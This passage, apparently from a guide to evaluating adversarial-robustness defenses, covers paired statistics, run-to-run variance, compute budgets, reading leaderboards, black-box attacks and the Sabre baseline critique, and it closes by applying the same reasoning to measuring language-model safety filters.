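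In tests by Croce and colleagues on 1,000 images, Kang's defense scored 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for its base model. The standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −6.1 to +2.7 points. The 1.7-point gap alone is no evidence that the defense does harm.

But that calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different images. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question when they have answered the same questions, and the same statistics apply to attacked images. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Only the others count. If $b$ images are correct only with the base model and $c$ only with the defended one, the standard error of the difference is

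$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Here are two invented patterns that would both produce the gap of 1.7 points:

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only with the base model | 20 images | 120 images |
| Correct only with the defended model | 3 images | 103 images |
| Difference | −1.7 points | −1.7 points |
| Paired standard error | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
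| Chance of so uneven a split if the models are equally robust | 0.05% | about 30% |

The last row comes from McNemar's test, which *Safety Game* (2025) uses to compare two methods on the same examples. The test treats each image the models disagree on as a toss of a fair coin. Twenty heads and three tails would be very surprising, but 120 heads and 103 tails would not, even though the difference is 17 in both cases. With a net difference of 17 images, the result is significant at the usual 5% level if the models disagree on fewer than about 75 images.

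Pairing also reduces the number of images needed to detect a difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.7 points, an unpaired comparison at around 50% accuracy needs about 13,600 images, more than the CIFAR-10 test set contains. If the models disagree on 5% of images, a paired comparison needs about 1,350.

The interaction is the average of $s_{DA}-s_A-s_D+s_0$ over all images, where each $s$ is 1 if that model classifies the image correctly under attack and 0 if it doesn't. Its standard error is the standard deviation of these per-image values divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of images.

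If a researcher tests a randomized defense ten times on each of 100 images, the sample size is still 100, so the researcher should average the ten results for each image before calculating the standard error. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping in language-model tests could make the standard error three times too small. The standard error, paired or not, also doesn't account for adversarial examples that the attack failed to find.

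### Variation between training runs

A paired test shows whether these two networks differ, but the gap might be larger or smaller in a second pair trained the same way. Gowal and colleagues trained one network ten times with identical settings and got a mean robust accuracy of 50.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. In *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021), four runs of a defense combined with PGD training had a standard deviation of 0.61 points. With this much variation, a gain measured from one run of each model is typically off by 0.3 to 0.9 points.

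Some methods' results vary far more than others. In the FastAT Benchmark, the standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.08 points for plain PGD training and 5.3 points for FGSM-RS, a single-step method.

Ordinary networks may be less predictable than adversarially trained ones at small budgets. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten ordinary networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed. Their clean accuracies were almost identical. But at a budget of about 2/255, the share of images for which a verification program could prove that no adversarial example existed had a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The program checked only 100 images per network. Proven robustness also isn't the same as accuracy under attack, which may vary by a different amount. The result is still a good reason to repeat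 the ordinary runs, which take little compute.

Three runs per model are enough to reveal a method that sometimes collapses, but too few to estimate a small gain precisely. If the gain has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across runs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean gain is ±1.2 points with three runs and ±0.4 with ten.

The comparison also needs enough runs for its statistical test to be able to detect a difference. *CÆNL* (2026), which uses no adversarial training, reports its results unusually thoroughly: six runs of each method with matching random seeds, AutoAttack on 5,000 images, two kinds of test, and a correction for making seven comparisons. One of the tests calculates how often randomly reversing the signs of the six differences would give a result as extreme as the real one. With six runs, the smallest possible p-value is 2 in 64, or about 3%. The correction multiplies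 this by seven, to about 22%, so that test could not have found a significant difference, however large. With ten runs, the smallest corrected p-value would be 1.4%.

However many runs there are, their average is a better result to report than the best run, because choosing the best run credits the method with luck. On a second dataset, made up of photographs of Mars, Le and Cao found that a network's good result on 50 images only weakly predicted its result on another 50.

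### What it costs, and what to leave out first

Adversarial training with $K$ attack steps needs $K+1$ forward and backward passes for each weight update, while ordinary training needs one. If the attack averages its gradient over $m$ random draws at each step, the number rises to $Km+1$. With ten steps, adversarial training takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training, or about 41 times with four draws per step.

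With $K=10$ and no averaging, a study that needs all four models and two separately trained controls requires 36 units of training, where one unit is an ordinary training run. Pan and Yao took just under two hours to train a ResNet-18 with PGD, so training all six models three times would take roughly 20 hours on one GPU, not counting tuning.

The final attacks can take more compute than the training. An attack with 1,000 steps on 10,000 images takes up to 10 million passes, compared with 55 million for 100 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. If the defense is randomized and the attack averages over 20 draws, that rises to 200 million. Attacking 1,000 images instead of 10,000 is often the best way to save compute, especially with a paired test.

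If the budget is still too small, leave models out in this order:

| Leave out | Units saved per run | What the study can no longer say |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained versions with a component missing | 11 each | Which component helps an adversarially trained network |
| The adversarially trained control | 11 | How much of the added gain comes from required retraining |
| The defense with adversarial training, as well as its control | 22 | Whether the defense adds anything to adversarial training, or how the two interact |
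| All adversarial training | 33 | Whether the defense is better than adversarial training |

Each ordinary model takes one unit to train, so there is little reason to omit it. The worst way to reduce training is to omit the adversarially trained baseline but keep the combination. Someone who only wants to know whether to add a defense to an existing adversarially trained system needs both of those models and can make cuts elsewhere.

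Single-step adversarial training saves compute, but the model can suddenly lose nearly all its robustness during training while clean accuracy stays high. *SORA* (2026) reports that the settings that work well for ELLE on CIFAR-10 don't overlap with those that work well on a set of medical images. It also points out that anyone who has to train repeatedly to find good settings might as well use a multi-step attack. Training a smaller network with proper PGD is a better way to save compute, although the results may not apply to larger networks.

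### A completed report

The following results are invented. The defense randomly transforms each image and requires retraining on transformed images. The attacker has white-box access and a budget of 8/255, and knows the transformations but not the random draws. The researchers trained every network five times and attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Adversarial training used ten steps, each averaged over four random draws when the defense was present.

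| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | SD between runs (robust) | Training cost | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | | | | | |
| Undefended | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 | 1× |
| Retrained, defense off | 94.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | shared with next row | 1× |
| Retrained, defense on | 91.0 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 1 | 5× |
| **Adversarial training** | | | | | |
| Undefended | 85.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 11 | 1× |
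| Trained with defense, defense off | 84.5 | 52.2 | 0.3 | shared with next row | 1× |
| Trained with defense, defense on | 83.0 | 52.8 | 0.4 | 41 | 5× |
| Larger undefended network | 86.0 | 52.6 | 0.3 | 41 | 4× |

The last row spends the defense's extra training computation on a bigger network instead. The gains, in percentage points, are:

| | Total | From retraining | From the defense at test time | 95% interval, training runs | 95% interval, test images |
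|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone gain | +9.0 | +3.0 | +6.0 | ±0.7 | ±0.6 |
| Added gain | +1.8 | +1.2 | +0.6 | ±0.6 | ±0.5 |
| Interaction | −7.2 | −1.8 | −5.4 | ±0.9 | ±0.7 |

The added gain is larger than either source of error, so it is probably real if the attacks were strong enough. But two thirds of it comes from training with the defense, not from running it at test time. Switching the defense off after training lowers robust accuracy by 0.6 points, raises clean accuracy by 1.5 points, and makes classification five times as fast. The larger undefended network is about as robust as the network with the full defense and three points more accurate on clean images. On a network without adversarial training, the defense adds five times as much robust accuracy, but the network is still 42 points less robust than one with adversarial training alone.

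## What published comparisons can and cannot show

Few published studies report results for as many models as the invented example. An incomplete study can still support some conclusions, depending on which of four scores it includes: the network's score with no defense ($R_0$), with only the new defense ($R_D$), with only adversarial training ($R_A$), or with both ($R_{DA}$).

| Design | Scores reported | What a reader can conclude | What a reader can't conclude |
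|---|---|---|---|
| No defense stacked | $R_0$, and $R_D$ for each defense | How much each defense helps an ordinary network | Whether any defense beats adversarial training or adds to it |
| All stacked, with the baseline | $R_A$, and $R_{DA}$ for each defense | How much each defense adds to adversarial training | What any defense does for an ordinary network |
| All stacked, no baseline | $R_{DA}$ for each defense | Which stacked system is the most robust | Whether any of the defenses helps at all |
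| Some stacked | $R_D$ for some defenses, $R_{DA}$ for others | Which complete system is the most robust | Which defense is better |
| Leaderboard | The best systems that teams submitted | Which listed system is the most robust | Which part of a system made it robust |

All of these conclusions also require good attacks, and conclusions about a single defense require matching networks.

Mahmood and colleagues did not combine any of the nine defenses they studied with adversarial training, so the gains they report apply to ordinary networks. Gonçalves and colleagues added every module they compared with A3 to an adversarially trained network and reported the baseline for that network, so their gains apply to adversarially trained networks.

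Readers can sometimes fill in a missing score. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores about zero under a good white-box attack at 8/255, so a missing $R_0$ matters little. A missing $R_A$ is much harder to guess because it depends on the training recipe. For the WideResNet-34-10 architecture, RobustBench lists 44.0% with the original PGD recipe and 58.0% with the best recipe that uses no extra or generated images. If a paper reports only a stacked score of 55% for this architecture, the new defense may have raised the score by 11 points or lowered it by 3.

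Studies that combine only some defenses with adversarial training are the easiest to misread. When Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine test-time defenses, Alfarra's defense scored 66.6% and Yoon's 33.7%, so Alfarra's was the better system overall. But Yoon's defense raised its base model's score from zero, while Alfarra's added nothing. Readers can tell this only because the re-test also reported each base model's score.

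### What a leaderboard rank means

RobustBench accepts a model only if it meets three conditions:

- its gradients are generally not zero
- it has no randomness, so it always gives the same image the same label
- it runs no optimization when it classifies an image

Croce and colleagues, who set up the leaderboard, explain that defenses that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without becoming much more robust. Testing such a defense properly requires designing an attack for it, which is slow and hard to standardize. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax them if reliable standard tests appear. For now, the rules exclude randomized defenses such as BaRT and defenses like Mao's that optimize each image, so a defense's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence that it is weak.

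The rules don't prevent every problem. k-WTA met them and scored 18.5% under AutoAttack, but AutoAttack's one black-box attack had done much better than its three white-box attacks, which is a known sign of gradient masking. When Croce and colleagues repeated the black-box attack from 30 starting points, the score fell to 7.4%.

The leaderboard also no longer keeps up with new work. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on it was from 2024. These are the top ten of the leaderboard's 98 defended CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, ranked by best known robust accuracy. The numbers in a network's name are its depth and width.

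| Rank | System | Robust accuracy | Generated training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 300 million |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 73.10% | 300 million |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 71.59% | 300 million |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 50 million |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% | 50 million |
| 6 | MixedNUTS (a robust and an ordinary network) | 69.71% | 50 million |
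| 7 | RaWideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 68.94% | 50 million |
| 8 | Adaptive smoothing (a robust and an ordinary network) | 68.06% | 50 million |
| 9 | WideResNet-28-10 with a newer training loss | 67.73% | 20 million |
| 10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.31% | 20 million |

All ten models are adversarially trained or contain a network that is, and all use far more images than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. RobustBench still marks six of them as using no extra data, presumably because their additional images came from generators trained only on CIFAR-10. The best model that uses neither extra nor generated images ranks 38th, with 58.1%.

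The top-ranked model doesn't necessarily use a new method. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* followed the training approach of the fifth-ranked model and beat it by 3.0 points, mainly with a larger network and six times as many generated images. By using computation more efficiently, it also gained about a point over the earlier model with a network a third of the size and the same amount of training computation. But it estimates that reaching human performance by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what its best model needed.

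To learn about a method from the leaderboard, look for entries that differ in only one respect. These pairs come close:

| What stays the same | What changes | Robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, from Gowal and colleagues' 2020 paper | Extra training images | 57.14% → 65.87% | +8.73 |
| 100 million generated images, from one 2021 paper | A small ResNet-18 becomes a WideResNet-70-16 | 58.50% → 66.10% | +7.60 |
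| WideResNet-28-10, 20 million generated images | The training loss (10th and 9th place) | 67.31% → 67.73% | +0.42 |

More data and a larger network made far more difference than the newer loss. The same loss also appears in 49th place, with a different network and no generated images, so the same method can have ranks forty places apart. The third pair comes from two different papers, whose training settings may differ in other ways, so even the 0.42-point difference may not be due to the loss.

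A model's rank also depends on which score is used. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack scores, which put MeanSparse first on all four leaderboards he studied. On RobustBench's best known scores, MeanSparse is second or third on each, always behind what appears to be the same network without it. Some gaps between models are also tiny. The top two ImageNet models score 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images if both were tested on the usual 5,000.

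The CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes one ordinarily trained network, a WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robustness. Comparing the robust models with it is enough to show that adversarial training works, but not how much clean accuracy the top model loses, because that model is much larger. Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinarily trained WideResNet-94-16 or WideResNet-70-16. He matched 184 robust models to ordinary ones, but for 94 of them he had to use a related architecture.

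### The attacker limits how much a defense can add

RobustBench assumes an attacker with full access to the model. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tests 13 black-box attacks, which lack that access, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The targets were two ImageNet classifiers with the same ResNet-50 architecture, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. Eleven of the attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time against the ordinary network, and the best succeeded about 90% of the time. None reached 17% against the adversarially trained network.

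That leaves little for a newer defense to improve. The next table compares attack success rates on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020 and on Swin-L, a much larger network from 2023 whose adversarial training also used pretraining and heavy data augmentation:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Swin-L | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (mostly white-box) | 43.84% | 25.98% | 17.86 |
| Square (queries the model) | 16.05% | 8.65% | 7.40 |
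| TREMBA (queries and substitute models) | 3.56% | 1.25% | 2.31 |
| LGV (substitute models only) | 2.92% | 1.03% | 1.89 |

Under LGV, even a perfect defense could improve on the older network by only 2.92 points. In a study that used only LGV, the two networks would look almost equally robust, although their scores under AutoAttack differ by 18 points. If LGV is the strongest attack an owner expects, the older and smaller network may be good enough. But a small gain under LGV doesn't mean that the newer defense is weak. And if a stacked system stops 99% of LGV attacks, nearly all of that protection may come from adversarial training.

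These low success rates depend partly on the substitute models. The attacks in the table that need substitutes used ordinarily trained ones. Djilani and colleagues tested BASES, another attack that combines substitutes with queries, against Swin-L. It succeeded on 1.26% of images with ordinarily trained substitutes and 12.55% with adversarially trained ones. Against an ordinary network, however, adversarially trained substitutes lowered success by 35 percentage points on average.

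Using the same substitute against all four models can therefore be unfair. An ordinary substitute makes the two adversarially trained models look more robust than they are, and a robust substitute does the same for the two ordinary models. Attacking every model with both kinds of substitute is better.

A system's rank can also depend on the attacker. The ImageNet version of MixedNUTS had the second-highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack of the nine defended models in the study. Yet seven of the black-box attacks were more successful against it than against older networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest this is because MixedNUTS contains an ordinary network, which resembles the attacker's substitute models.

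The paper's summary reports that adversarial training cut Square's success rate from 79% to 16%, but elsewhere the paper gives 79% as the rate at a budget of 16/255. The two success rates may come from different budgets, so the comparison needs checking.

### When the baseline is wrong

A study can include the right models and still misreport one of them. Sabre, a defense published in 2024 at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, filters noise out of an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, points out that the Sabre paper listed adversarial training at about 30% accuracy on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, when earlier work had reached about 90%. A defense that scores 93% seems to add 63 points if the baseline is 30%, but it adds only 3 if the baseline is 90%.

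Sabre's inventors replied that they had used seven attack steps in adversarial training, while the better-known result used 40. The smaller number of steps may explain the low score, but it means they compared Sabre with a weak version of adversarial training. A reader could have noticed the problem by looking up the usual score.

Two other results in the Sabre paper should have raised doubts. It reported 92.66% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, which is large enough to turn every image into the same plain gray, so no classifier can be that robust. The inventors answered that an attack won't necessarily find the changes that would fool the model. That is true, but it means the score reflects the attack's failure to find them rather than the model's robustness. On a set of speech recordings, accuracy was higher under PGD (95.68%) than without an attack (83.57%), which the inventors attributed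 to Sabre's noise removal.

The evaluation of Sabre had replaced the defense's real gradient with a much less useful approximation. Carlini changed one line of code to restore it, and accuracy fell to 0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network without Sabre does far better.

Carlini also criticized the paper for not testing Sabre with its components removed. The inventors replied that an appendix did this for the "non-core" components, but that doesn't show what the core ones contribute. After the first attack, the inventors added a step to the code that rounds every MNIST pixel to black or white. Carlini's next attack succeeded 21% of the time against this version, but an earlier study had found only 13% success against rounding alone. When he let pixels take eleven values instead of two, the attack succeeded every time. The rounding therefore seems to have provided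 all the robustness, and the rest of Sabre may have reduced it.

The inventors revised the code twice more. Carlini lowered the accuracy of those versions to 0% and 4%.

### The same problem with language models

Researchers often test a filter or a protective prompt on a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests. Suppose such a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests by itself, and a filter raises the number stopped to 96. The filter has stopped 6 of the 10 requests that the model would have answered. At that rate, it might stop 60 of 100 when used with a model that has no refusal training, but it could also stop far more or fewer, because those 10 requests may not be typical. To find out, researchers need to test both kinds of model with and without the filter and report all the scores. They should also report how many harmless requests each version refuses, which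 corresponds to the loss of clean accuracy in an image classifier.

The base model's training can also determine whether an added defense works. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that, for models that take both images and text, extra computation at answering time can help a lot against attacks if training has prepared the model to apply its security instructions to attacked inputs. Testing only an unprepared model could miss most of that benefit. Most of the models it tested were small, though, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) warns against drawing broad conclusions from a few model sizes and a fixed amount of computation, because giving the attacker or defender more computation could change the result drastically.

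### Questions to ask of a comparison table

- Which of the four models does it include, and does every defense have its own base model's score beside it?
- Do the base models have the same architecture, training recipe and number of images, counting generated ones?
- Is the score for adversarial training close to what others have published for the same network and budget?
- What could the attacker see and do, and did the attack bring the undefended models down to their known scores?
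- Did anyone design an attack for the complete defense?
- Are any of the numbers impossible, such as higher accuracy under attack than without one?
- What did each defense cost in clean accuracy and computation?
- Is the gain larger than the variation between test images and between training runs?
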